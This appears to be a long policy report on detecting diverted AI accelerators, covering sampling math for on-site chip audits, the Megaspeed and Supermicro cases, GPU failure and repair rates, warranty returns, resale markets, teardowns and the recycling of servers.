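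How far a refusal should raise suspicion depends on how often innocent hosts refuse. To use invented numbers, suppose the inspectors believe there is a 30 percent chance that a building holds diverted chips, and that 80 percent of guilty hosts would refuse an inspection. If 20 percent of innocent hosts would also refuse, a refusal raises the probability to 63 percent (0.24 divided by 0.24 + 0.14). If 60 percent of innocent hosts would refuse, because inspections threaten their secrets, the probability rises only to 36 percent. Managed access rules that protect legitimate secrets therefore help the accuser as well as the host, because they give innocent hosts less reason to refuse, which makes a refusal stronger evidence of guilt.

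When a host refuses access, the alternatives it offers can be more informative than the refusal. The chemical weapons annex requires a host that limits access to make every reasonable effort to settle the concern by other means. An innocent operator could show inspectors its electricity bills, its purchase records and a few servers, chosen by the inspectors and moved to a neutral room. A guilty operator would have to invent an explanation, which inspectors could check. Syria told the IAEA that some suspicious material was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but Baker notes that the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration.

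A treaty could also specify in advance the penalty for refusing an inspection. BIS already does something similar when a host government blocks an end-use check. An AI agreement could suspend chip deliveries to the operator, or to the whole country, until inspectors had been inside the building. The other parties could then respond without first having to prove what was in it. The penalty would have little effect on a state that no longer needed imported chips, which would also be the hardest kind of state to inspect.

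## How many chips have to be examined

An inspector who gets into a building with 10,000 accelerators doesn't have time to test them all, and usually doesn't need to. If someone has removed or swapped a large number, a random sample of a few hundred will almost certainly include at least one irregular chip, meaning one that is missing, fake, altered or present without a lawful record of sale. The detection probability is the chance that an inspection of a given size finds at least one irregular chip if a given number are irregular.

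### The sampling formula

Suppose a site has N chips, d of them irregular, and the inspector examines n chips chosen at random, never the same one twice. The inspector misses the violation only if all d irregular chips are among the N − n that nobody examined. For the first irregular chip, the chance of this is (N − n)/N. If it escapes, N − n − 1 unexamined chips remain out of N − 1, so the second escapes with a chance of (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying the d fractions gives β, the exact probability of missing them all:

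β = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1)

This is awkward to solve for n. But the fractions are nearly equal, so replacing each of them with the middle one, 1 − n/(N − (d − 1)/2), changes very little. β is then roughly that fraction to the power d, which gives the sample size:

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

The IAEA sets sample sizes for nuclear inspections the same way, using an approximation of the exact probability, according to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. The table applies the formula to 10,000 chips, accepting a 5 percent chance that the sample includes none of the chips inspectors are looking for.

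| Irregular chips among 10,000 | Chips to examine |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The number of chips an inspector has to examine depends much more on the share that are irregular than on the size of the site. If 1 percent of a million chips are irregular, the inspector needs to examine 299, only five more than at the site with 10,000. Smaller violations require examining more chips, so somebody has to decide how small a violation is worth finding. The IAEA sets d at the number of defects that would add up to a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb, but there is no agreed equivalent for chips.

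### From the list to the floor, and back

Baker describes two directions in which inspectors can audit a site. In one, the list-to-floor audit, they draw serial numbers from a list and ask to see those chips. This detects chips that have left the site or never arrived. The list should come from the seller, because an operator that has sent 500 chips to China can leave them off its own list.

Inspectors need to do two kinds of audit. In a list-to-floor audit, they pick chips from the sales records and look for them in the racks, which finds missing chips. In a floor-to-list audit, they pick chips from the racks and look them up in the sales records, which finds chips that should not be there. If an operator has added 1,000 smuggled chips to 20,000 lawful ones, it will pass a list-to-floor audit because every chip on the list is present. An operator that has lost 1,000 of its 20,000 chips will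 pass a floor-to-list audit because every remaining chip has a good record.

By the formula, 62 lookups would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those 1,000 smuggled chips, but only if the inspector picks chips from all over the building. Operators tend to install a delivery together, so the smuggled chips may fill a few neighboring racks. Reading all 64 chips in one rack of eight servers would then be more like checking a single chip, with about a 5 percent chance of finding a smuggled one.

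Someone who already has a machine's serial number can check it against shipping records without an audit. In November 2026, Bloomberg used serial numbers from Chinese documents to report that a Gigabyte system with 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data center. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, matched the numbers to a server it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). The company said it did not know how the server had reached China. One match was enough to identify the first buyer, whom Gigabyte did not name. But the numbers came from paperwork, so an inspector would still have to read them from the machine to confirm that it was there.

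### Ten serial numbers from Megaspeed's list

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Suppose the company could not produce the other 50,000. If inspectors picked a serial number at random from the sales list, the company would have a 63 percent chance (86,000 divided by 136,000) of being able to produce that chip. The chance that it could produce all ten chips in a random sample is 0.63 to the tenth power, or about 1 percent, so checking ten chips would expose the gap about 99 percent of the time.

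Sales lists also contain innocent errors, such as when a technician replaces a faulty chip and nobody updates the record. If 1 percent of entries had such errors, a sample of ten chips would produce at least one false alarm about 10 percent of the time, but three or more only about once in 9,000 audits. If 50,000 chips were gone, the inspector would find on average three or four of the ten missing, which clerical errors could hardly explain.

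Drawing ten serial numbers would show that chips are missing but give little indication of how many. An inspector who drew 400 could estimate the number missing to within about 6,400 either way, with 95 percent confidence. Epoch AI's current range for diverted chips at Megaspeed is zero to 50,000, so 400 checks would narrow it considerably.

These results depend on how many of the chips Megaspeed has in storage. A boxed chip isn't missing, so the inspector has to give the company a chance to produce it from a warehouse. Otherwise, ten draws would wrongly indicate that chips were missing even if all 50,000 were in their boxes. If 45,000 of them were in warehouses and 5,000 were gone, ten draws would have a 31 percent chance of finding a missing chip, and the inspector would need 80 draws to reach 95 percent.

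In mid-December 2025, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all the products sent to Megaspeed, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). If that means 99 percent, 1,360 chips could still be missing. Testing the 99 percent figure would take about 300 draws.

Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census avoids sampling error, but it is only as reliable as the check behind each entry, and Megaspeed is paying for this one. If BIS drew 300 serial numbers from Nvidia's records and watched someone switch on each chip, the result would be more convincing than a spreadsheet listing 136,000 chips. Megaspeed would have to let the inspectors in. It says it cooperated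 with American inspections, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed after concerns about its resistance to inspections (The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026)).

### When the check itself can fail

The formula assumes that an inspector who examines an irregular chip will recognize it. If the inspector recognizes it only with probability p, the chance of catching any given irregular chip falls from n/N to about p × n/N. To keep the same detection probability, the inspector has to divide the original sample size by p. For 100 irregular chips among 10,000, the sample grows from 294 to 588 if p is 50 percent, and to about 2,940 if p is 10 percent.

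The required sample can be larger than the number of chips at the site. For a site with 10,000 chips, 10 of them irregular, and a p of 25 percent, the formula gives a sample of about 10,350. Even an inspector who examined every chip would have only a 94 percent chance of finding an irregular one. If p is zero, inspectors can't detect irregular chips with any sample size.

An inspector who reads only labels may miss fake machines, because forged labels like those alleged in the Supermicro case can match the sales list. Switching on machines chosen at random works much better. If half the machines in a warehouse are fake, switching on five gives a 97 percent chance of finding at least one fake. If one in twenty is fake, the inspector has to switch on 59 for a 95 percent chance.

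Dividing by p also assumes that the inspector has an independent chance of catching each fake. Suppose an expert thinks a label check has a 10 percent chance of catching a forgery. This could mean that one forged label in ten has a visible flaw, in which case checking more labels helps. It could also mean there is a 10 percent chance that the forger made the same visible mistake on every label. Checking more labels then can't raise the detection probability above 10 percent, because if the first label is convincing, so are the others. The second case is probably more common, since a smuggler with thousands of machines is likely to print the labels in one batch.

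Inspectors who count machines rather than chips can also miss chips that have been removed. Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, described the Megaspeed catalog as "servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs". This suggests that Nvidia's teams counted machines and calculated the number of chips from the machines' models. If so, they might not have noticed if someone had removed accelerators from a server.

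Nuclear inspectors combine quick methods with precise ones. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, measurements that leave the material intact have an uncertainty of 1 to 10 percent, while laboratory analysis has an uncertainty of 0.1 to 1 percent. Only laboratory analysis can find small, consistent shortfalls, so inspectors use it on some of the items. At a data center, inspectors could similarly read the label on every server they pass, switch on the ones in the random sample, and open a few of those to look for chips with a forged electronic identity.

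### Keeping the operator from preparing

The operator must not know the sample in advance. Suppose a site has lost 1,000 of its 10,000 chips. An inspector who draws 50 serial numbers on the spot will find at least one missing more than 99 percent of the time. But if the operator learns the 50 numbers a week earlier, it needs to bring back or imitate only about five chips.

The inspectors should take the full list first and draw the sample inside the building. The host may suspect them of using a supposedly random sample to look at a particular customer's machines. To keep either side from steering the selection, each can write down a secret number, and the sum of the two can seed a public random number generator.

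Operators with several sites can also move hardware during the count. Suppose two sites should have 5,000 chips each, but each has only 4,500. Before the first count, a truck moves 500 chips from the second site to the first, leaving 5,000 at the first and 4,000 at the second. After the inspectors finish at the first site, the truck takes 1,000 chips to the second. Both sites appear complete, and the inspectors don't notice that 1,000 chips are missing. They can prevent this by stopping all movement between sites until both counts are over, or detect it by reading the chips' electronic identities and looking for any that appear in both counts. The second method works only if they read every chip, because two samples of a few hundred would include few of the same chips.

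### Inspector-hours and seals

A site with 10,000 accelerators has about 1,250 servers. A random sample of 294 chips will be spread over about 265 of them, and the inspectors will have to restart each one. Reading the other chips in a restarted server takes little extra time, so they should read all eight.

If a restart and reading take 45 minutes and a pair of inspectors can watch four servers at once, the job takes about 100 inspector-hours, or two working days for four pairs. If the host allows each pair only one server at a time, it takes about 400 inspector-hours. Looking for ten irregular chips instead of 100 would mean restarting more than 1,100 servers, nearly the whole site. Even 400 inspector-hours would be modest by nuclear standards, since a full inventory at a large nuclear facility may take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, according to an IAEA article that Baker cites.

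Tamper-evident seals can shorten later visits, but only if most servers have one. If inspectors sealed only the 265 servers they had tested, a new random sample a year later would include only about 56 of them. It would be better to read and seal every server on arrival, before it goes into use. Later teams could then check most of their sample by looking at the seals. The first reading could not take a server's label on trust, because the seal would preserve any mistake.

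Every repair breaks a seal, which limits how much inspection work the seals save. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimates that about 5 percent of data center accelerators fail each year. At that rate, about a third of eight-chip servers would have to be opened within a year because of chip failures alone. The same paper cites a failure rate of about 28 percent on Titan, an older American supercomputer. At that rate, fewer than one in ten eight-chip servers would still have an intact seal after a year.

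### Sampling plans from 2023

In the CNAS paper, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald propose that BIS keep a registry of exported chips and pick serial numbers from it at random every two weeks. Owners would mail the selected chips to one of 30 American commercial offices abroad. Staff would spend under ten minutes checking each chip's identity and looking for tampering, then return it within a day or two. A full program would cost about $11 million a year, nearly all of it for staff and other fixed costs.

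*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) has the more ambitious aim of finding out whether anyone has used chips for a forbidden training run. Inspectors would confirm each chip's serial number, look for tampering, and read a log of occasional traces the chip had saved of the model it was training. Shavit's formula allows for the chance that a chip took part in the run but saved no trace, which has the same effect as a p below one. If chips save one trace every ten days on average and the inspection period is 30 days, that p is about 95 percent. Baker uses a simplified version of the formula to estimate the cost of a treaty.

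All three plans aim for a 90 percent chance of detection, but the workloads are very different.

| Plan | Chips in the pool | Violation to detect | Checks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 1 million exported chips | 10,000 smuggled chips, within six months | about 460 |
| Shavit | 10 million, each three times as fast as an H100 | A training run of 10^25 operations, within 30 days of its end | about 232,000 |
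| Baker | 2.5 billion | 10,000 to 100,000 chips used for a year | 58,000 to 580,000 |

The difference comes from the share of chips involved. CNAS is looking for one chip in 100. A training run the size of Shavit's example could use as few as 105 of the faster chips for a year, or about one in 95,000. Shavit estimates that an inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so the plan would need about 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. Baker deliberately assumes a pool far larger than today's and compares the work with the roughly 140,000 items and 25,000 seals that the IAEA examines each year.

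Later work has weakened parts of the CNAS plan. Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET judged mail-in inspections not secure enough, and on-site checks take longer than ten minutes. Estimates of smuggling have also risen. In 2023, Fist and Grunewald guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. Epoch AI reports that they later estimated 140,000 for 2024. Epoch itself estimates that the chips smuggled through 2025 hold about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. If they make up a similar share of the world's AI chips, checking about 100 chips drawn at random from a worldwide registry would be enough to find a missing one.

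A worldwide sample would therefore mostly confirm what is already known. BIS would learn more by sampling each buyer separately, because it could then tell whose chips were missing. Detecting a 5 percent loss at one buyer with 95 percent confidence takes at most 59 checks. If 500 foreign buyers held most of the exported chips, BIS would need about 29,500 checks a year, just within the 30,000 that the full CNAS program could handle. It could visit trusted cloud companies less often, as CNAS suggests, and use some of the time saved to check buyers that had never shown anyone a working machine.

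## Repair, warranty returns and resale

Some chips leave the building during their working life, so an inspector could examine them without going inside. The owner may send a chip away because it has failed, replace it with a faster model, or sell it to raise money. Once the chip is on a technician's or dealer's workbench, anyone there can read its serial number in a minute without interrupting a training run.

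Failures are a steadier source of chips than upgrades, which seem to have released few so far. Newer accelerators do much more work per watt, so operators with limited electricity have a reason to replace old ones. But the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020 (Goedecke, *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*).

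### How often chips fail for good

The usual baseline for chip failure rates is Meta's training of its Llama 3 language models on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributes 58.7 percent of them, about 246, to the GPUs. If each of those interruptions had been caused by a different chip breaking, about 10 percent of the chips would break in a year at that rate.

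That rate is too high, because a brief error can halt a training run and still leave the chip usable. A restart on the same hardware was enough for 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, and for 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs, according to figures cited in *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026). The other failures needed a reset, a repair or a replacement, and a reset leaves the chip where it is.

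Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200s, which are newer chips. Ten of the failures produced an error code from a GPU. For eight of those, the standard remedy is to restart the program or reset the chip. In the other two, the GPU had dropped off its server's internal connection, which calls for a reboot and possibly the supplier's help. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (September 2026) covers 18 weeks of GPUs answering users' requests, and most of the failures there also left the GPUs usable.

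Some lasting faults develop in the memory. Recent Nvidia accelerators have spare rows of memory cells and substitute one when a row goes bad. The substitution fails once that part of the memory has no spares left. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff at a University of Illinois computing center replace GPUs that keep reporting this failure.

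Meta's interruption rate has fallen since Llama 3. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs, compared with 3.8 calculated from the Llama 3 figures. Of the 678 interruptions the paper classifies, 214 came from the GPU itself, mostly from its memory. With eight GPUs to a server, this is a yearly fault rate of 3.3 percent of chips. Another 122 interruptions involved devices on the server's internal connections, some of them GPUs, and including all of these raises the rate to 5.2 percent. If restarts fix between 22.7 and 73 percent of these faults, about 1 to 4 percent of chips a year need more than a restart. These figures exclude chips that staff remove between jobs.

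*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites higher hardware failure rates, of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, and reports that the vendor had to carry out many of the repairs. If IBM was counting eight-chip servers and each failure involved one faulty chip, 3 to 7.5 percent of chips would fail each year.

Data from the old supercomputer Titan can support very different estimates of GPU failure rates. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, derives a rate of 30 percent a year from an average GPU life of 2.8 years. But Goedecke points out that more than 95 percent of GPUs in the best-cooled part of the machine survived for three years, a loss of under 2 percent a year. Some of Titan's original GPUs failed unusually early and their replacements lasted longer, so its average is a poor guide to the lifespan of accelerators in general.

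### Repairs for 466,000 chips

The 5 percent annual rate that CNAS assumed in 2023 is therefore reasonable, if slightly high for a well-run data center. At that rate, the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled would need about 23,000 repairs a year. The table shows how the number of repairs changes with the rate.

| Yearly failure rate | Basis | Repairs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Meta's newer data, low end | about 4,700 |
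| 5 percent | CNAS's 2023 assumption | about 23,000 |
| 10 percent | Llama 3, if every GPU interruption was a broken chip | about 47,000 |
| 20 to 50 percent | Industry sources in China | about 93,000 to 233,000 |

The last row comes from BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (July 2025), a Reuters report. Its sources said that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, and that some H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years. Smuggled chips may well fail more often than Meta's, since their owners can't call the maker for help. But more than half of the smuggled chips arrived in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so most haven't had long to wear out.

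The size of the repair trade offers a rough check. Reuters found about a dozen small firms in China offering to fix AI chips. One in Shenzhen was repairing up to 500 a month, and another could repair up to 200. If the other ten or so could each repair 50 to 200 a month, the whole trade could repair roughly 14,400 to 32,400 chips a year.

About 309,000 smuggled chips were in China by July 2025, assuming half of that year's arrivals had come by then. If 5 percent needed repair each year, that would have meant about 15,000 repairs a year, which the dozen firms could more or less have managed. At 20 percent, it would have meant 62,000, about twice the higher estimate of the firms' capacity. Their capacity therefore fits a single-digit rate better than the rate the repair industry quotes, which may be too high because repairers mostly see chips that break.

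The check is loose because the firms also repair A100s that Nvidia sold lawfully before the ban, and because some owners never send a faulty chip away. In Lablup's cluster, operators gave suspect servers small jobs instead of large training jobs. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the exclusions from large jobs. An owner who can't get a replacement has even more reason to do this, which keeps the faulty chip in the building.

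### Sending a chip back to the seller

Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces defective GPUs under warranty, which normally lasts three years, according to Reuters' sources. When a faulty unit is returned, the seller has custody of it and can read its identity without a search warrant or a treaty. Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026) calculates that Nvidia paid $894 million in warranty claims in 2025, up from $81 million in 2024. These figures are dollar totals that include gaming cards as well as AI chips, so the number of returned accelerators is unknown.

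A request for help can give the maker useful information before any hardware arrives. The customer has to identify the unit and give an address for the replacement, and a server's diagnostic log may list all eight of its accelerators. If the maker sold the server to a cloud company in Malaysia and a different company in another country asks for help, the maker has a lead, but it still has to find out how the server got there, because a lawful second-hand sale would look the same.

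Owners of diverted chips avoid warranty returns because they know a return would put the chip in the maker's hands. In an older Reuters report that TechPowerUp reposted, a buyer looking for two to four A100s said that vendors had quoted $19,150 each and warned that there would be "no warranty or support". A smuggler could still use the warranty by taking a broken chip back across the border and having the original buyer return it. The maker would then have custody of a chip that had worked in China, possibly without realizing it. The chip's record of memory repairs would show that it had been used, but not where.

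A lack of warranty claims can also be evidence that chips have been diverted. Suppose a company has bought 1,000 accelerators and says it is using them all. At a failure rate of 5 percent, about 50 should break in a year. Even at 1 percent, the chance that none breaks is about one in 23,000. If the company never asks for a repair, the seller should ask to see the machines. This test works only for large buyers, because with 100 chips and the lower rate, the chance of a year without failures is 37 percent. Company-1, the Southeast Asian firm in the Supermicro case, allegedly bought about 8,000 servers. If it had really been running them, it should have had at least several hundred faulty chips a year.

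A buyer can have innocent reasons for making no warranty claims. Chips in storage don't wear out, which matters for a company like Megaspeed, and a large operator may keep its own spares. The claims may also have gone to another company. Warranty Week notes that manufacturers that build Nvidia chips into their own graphics cards give their own warranties, and server makers do much the same. An investigator would need to combine the records of the chip maker, the server maker and any repair contractor before concluding that a buyer had made no claims.

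Software suppliers may also have useful records. After a hardware replacement in Lablup's cluster, the affected servers could not rejoin for hours because nobody had renewed their GPU licenses. A supplier that ties licenses to particular hardware can see when a customer replaces a chip, even if the chip maker never hears about it. Owners of smuggled chips can avoid creating these records by using free software.

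Support staff may visit a site before anything breaks. Epoch AI quotes a press account of a broker called William, whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled, so the inspection evidently did not prevent the diversion.

### What the export rules forbid

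Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China. General Prohibition Ten, part of the American export regulations that BIS enforces, also applies to a diverted chip wherever it goes. It forbids anyone to buy, store, use, transport or service an item that they know was exported illegally. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the export was illegal, so a company can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

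If technicians at a lawful repair center discover that a returned chip was smuggled, they cannot legally repair it and send it back, or even store it, without permission from BIS. The company should report the chip to BIS and ask to hold and examine it. Without a clear procedure, the easiest course is to refuse the claim and return the chip to the customer, which loses the best opportunity to trace it. Sales contracts could let the seller keep a returned chip while BIS investigates. BIS could also promise a quick answer, since a seller that expects months of paperwork has less reason to check where a returned chip has been.

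### The independent workshops

General Prohibition Ten formally applies to the Shenzhen workshops too, but Chinese law does not forbid their work. The workshops test software, repair fans, find faults in circuit boards and memory, and replace broken parts. The larger of the two firms in the Reuters report charges between 10,000 and 20,000 yuan per GPU ($1,400 to $2,800), and has a room for 256 servers where it tests repairs under data center conditions. An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". But customers pay about a tenth of a chip's value to have it repaired, so they appear to find the chips worth using without that support.

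Such a repair workshop would be a valuable source for investigators. At 500 chips a month, a single firm handles 6,000 a year, nearly five times the 1,264 chips in the Malaysian and Taiwanese seizures. The chips have also already reached their users, so one workshop's list of serial numbers and customers would connect the maker's sales records to the people running the hardware, which an airport seizure can't do.

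The workshop has no duty to share that list and good commercial reasons not to. Reuters' sources would speak only anonymously, to avoid attention from either government. An unofficial visitor may get further than an inspector. *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market*, an Online Journalism Awards entry, describes how the hardware reviewers Gamers Nexus spent three weeks in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan meeting suppliers, middlemen, users and repair shops for a documentary. This shows that an outsider can gain access. Checking serial numbers against sales records would also require the maker's cooperation.

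If a repair workshop moves a working processor from a damaged board to a sound one, the label on the sound board no longer identifies the processor. The examiner then needs to read the processor's identity electronically, and should record the identities of both the board and the processor in case they lead to different buyers.

### Chips for sale

The other way to get custody of a chip is to buy one. Sellers of smuggled accelerators have to find customers, so part of the trade is public. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports 132 domestic listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers stated their stock, listings for servers averaged about 1,200 GPUs and listings for separate cards about 400. The implied total was around 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

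CNAS warns that these figures are patchy and probably unreliable, and its own estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in all of 2024 supports the warning. Sellers are unlikely to have had the equivalent of 70 percent of that total in stock in December, when buyers wanted the chips urgently. Some sellers were probably advertising goods they only hoped to obtain, and several may have listed the same servers.

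Many of the listings had photographs, but a photograph doesn't prove that the seller has the goods. A buyer can ask for a new picture that shows the serial label next to a code word the buyer has just chosen. If the maker recognizes the number, investigators may have a lead without paying for anything. But a careful seller will cover the number, and a dishonest one can copy a label from another machine. The buyer should therefore insist on seeing the server switched on before paying.

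Used chips may become easier to find as owners run short of money or leave the business. The second Shenzhen workshop rented out GPUs until 2025, when it switched to repairing them. A used server is more useful to an investigator than a new one, because the investigator may be able to learn from its logs and seller where it was used.

### What the Huawei teardowns found

Chinese chips provide the best public example of what an examiner can learn with full custody. TechInsights (2025), a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to see who made them, announced that August that it had received an Ascend 910C, then Huawei's leading AI accelerator, but did not say how. By October it had examined several samples. It concluded that Taiwan's TSMC had made the processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and found components from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg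 Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

In an earlier examination, TechInsights helped reveal that Huawei's Ascend 910B contained silicon made by TSMC despite American sanctions on Huawei, and TSMC faced a possible $1 billion fine, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech*. The examiners did not need a serial number or Huawei's cooperation, because they could identify the factory from the silicon itself.

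The teardown could show that TSMC made the die, but not who ordered it or whether TSMC knew that Huawei would get it. Dates matter for the memory too, since a company may have bought older parts before a restriction took effect. Investigators still had to check the manufacturer's records, as they would with a diverted H100. The finding may not hold for Huawei's next generation of chips, because Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 to depend much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

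China responded to the October findings within days, barring TechInsights on 9 October from doing business with any organization or individual in the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025). The government's stated reasons included military-technical cooperation with Taiwan and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. TechInsights can still take apart chips it obtains elsewhere, but a Chinese seller now breaks Chinese law by supplying it. Future samples may have to pass through intermediaries, which would make the chain of custody harder to document.

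### Buying a chip as a test

A test purchase of a smuggled accelerator would be simpler than a teardown because the buyer only needs to identify the chip. But General Prohibition Ten covers buying as well as servicing, so the purchase may be illegal. Investigators would be buying the chip because they suspect it was smuggled, so they would need permission from BIS. A research group or newspaper should get that permission in writing before paying.

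Buying diverted chips also gives money to smugglers. Twenty single cards, one from each of 20 vendors, would cost about $600,000 at $30,000 each. The Financial Times, cited by Epoch AI, estimated that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips reached China between April and July 2025, so the purchases would add well under 0.1% to that trade. A server with eight B200s cost more than 3 million yuan (about $418,000) in China in 2025, and the objection would be stronger if agencies bought whole servers every month and vendors came to rely on those sales.

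If the serial numbers of 20 purchased chips led back to 20 different first buyers, the diversion would be widespread and hard to stop. If 15 led to the same cloud company, BIS would know to inspect that company next. But purchased chips, like seized ones, are a skewed sample, because they come only from sellers who advertise. Vendors who sell one card to a stranger may not use the same suppliers as brokers who deliver hundreds of servers to a regular customer.

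A broken chip has often reached its final user, unlike most chips on sale. A failed accelerator that a workshop sells for parts costs far less than a working one and has probably spent years in someone's server rack. Its serial number would let inspectors trace the first buyer, and the workshop would know who had brought it in.

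## Decommissioning, recycling and scrap

Chips that nobody will repair or buy go to a recycler, who may handle thousands of them and rarely has a stake in where they came from. An examiner can inspect them there without entering a data center, and the owner doesn't want them back. But the chips may arrive many years after they were diverted, and the recycler's job is to destroy them.

### From the rack to the shredder

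To retire a server, technicians move its work to other machines, disconnect it and mark it as removed in the operator's inventory. They then wipe or shred its drives, which may hold model weights or customers' data. The accelerators need little wiping because their main memory loses its contents when the power is off. Wiping the rest of the server may erase logs in its built-in management computer that an investigator could use as evidence. A small permanent memory on the accelerator's board usually survives, and it stores the accelerator's serial number and a record of memory repairs.

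Many operators then hand the server to a disposal contractor, who tests it and sells whatever still works. Workers remove the heat sinks, batteries and steel case from what is left. A shredder cuts the circuit boards into pieces a few centimeters across, and a smelter or chemical plant recovers the copper, gold and palladium.

| Stage | Who holds the chip | What an examiner could identify |
|---|---|---|
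| Removal from the rack | Operator | The chip, its server and its place in the building |
| Arrival at the contractor | Contractor | The server's label, and the chip if someone opens the case |
| Testing | Contractor | The chip, electronically |
| Resale | Dealer or new owner | The chip, but little about its earlier use |
| Dismantling | Recycler | Marks on the board and processor, and the electronic identity if the chip still works |
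| Shredding | Recycler | At best, the type of chip |
| Metal recovery | Smelter | Nothing |

Nobody can identify an individual chip after it has been shredded. A laboratory might recognize the design from a large fragment of silicon, much as TechInsights recognized TSMC's work in Huawei's processors, but it could not tell which H100 the fragment came from.

The contractor's test bench is the best place for inspectors to look for diverted chips, because the machine is already switched on and the test software can read every accelerator's serial number. Saving those readings would cost almost nothing. Contractors have little reason to do so now because their customers mostly worry about data, so a certificate of destruction is more likely to list the drives than the machine's eight accelerators. An operator hiding diverted chips can also bypass the contractor by buying its own shredder.

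### When the chips of 2024 and 2025 will arrive

Few recent accelerators have been decommissioned. As of early 2026, Amazon had not retired any A100 servers. Microsoft's cloud service withdrew its main machines with the older V100 chips in September 2025, more than seven years after first offering them, and some of those chips may have been put to other uses.

Company accounts suggest somewhat shorter lives. In January 2025 Amazon began writing off some of its servers over five years instead of six, citing the faster pace of AI development. Meta moved to five and a half years for most of its servers. These are accounting estimates, and a company can keep using a server after its book value reaches zero. Owners in China have more reason than most to do so, because they can't easily buy a replacement.

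| Time in use | Installed in 2024 | Installed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 2029 | 2030 |
| Six years | 2030 | 2031 |
| Eight years | 2032 | 2033 |
| Six years, then three with a second owner | 2033 | 2034 |

Since more than half of the smuggled chips arrived in 2025, most of them would reach a recycler in the early 2030s. Some will fail and get there sooner. If half of the roughly 23,000 that may break each year are beyond repair, about 12,000 a year are already becoming scrap. Repair workshops probably keep many of these for parts.

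By 2031 it may be too late to charge the original smuggler, because the general time limit for charging a federal crime in the United States is five years. Later dealings in the same chip can be separate offenses, however. The first buyer may have closed down long before then. But if it is still ordering new accelerators, an old chip's serial number gives BIS a good reason to visit.

Old chips would be more useful for correcting the estimates, especially Epoch AI's assumption that prosecutors and reporters have uncovered about 25 percent of diversion. Suppose a recycler found 200 diverted chips and the makers matched each one to its original order. Investigators could then count how many came from orders that had already appeared in an indictment or news report. If 50 did, the share would be 25 percent, give or take six points. The real margin would be wider, because chips from one order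 tend to be scrapped together and one recycler's customers may not be typical. Even so, the count would check the estimate against a sample that wasn't drawn from known cases.

### The law on electronic waste

Waste law gives officials a reason, separate from export controls, to look at discarded hardware. The Basel Convention, the main treaty on the international waste trade, has covered all electronic waste since 1 January 2025. Before then, countries could ship many kinds of non-hazardous electronic scrap without its controls. According to the published answers of the convention's secretariat, the exporting state must now notify the importing state and any transit states in writing, and the importing state must give written consent before the shipment leaves. A movement document travels with the waste until its disposal. Customs officers have had a separate tariff code for electronic waste,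 85.49, since 2022.

A shipment without notice or consent counts as illegal traffic. If the exporter is at fault, its government must normally ensure that the waste is taken back within 30 days of learning about the shipment, or disposed of properly if return is impractical. Environmental officers therefore have a lawful reason to open the container, but the chips may soon go back to the people who sent them. The officers would need an arrangement with BIS or the chipmakers to read the serial numbers before that happens, because the paperwork lists only the type and quantity of waste and the companies involved.

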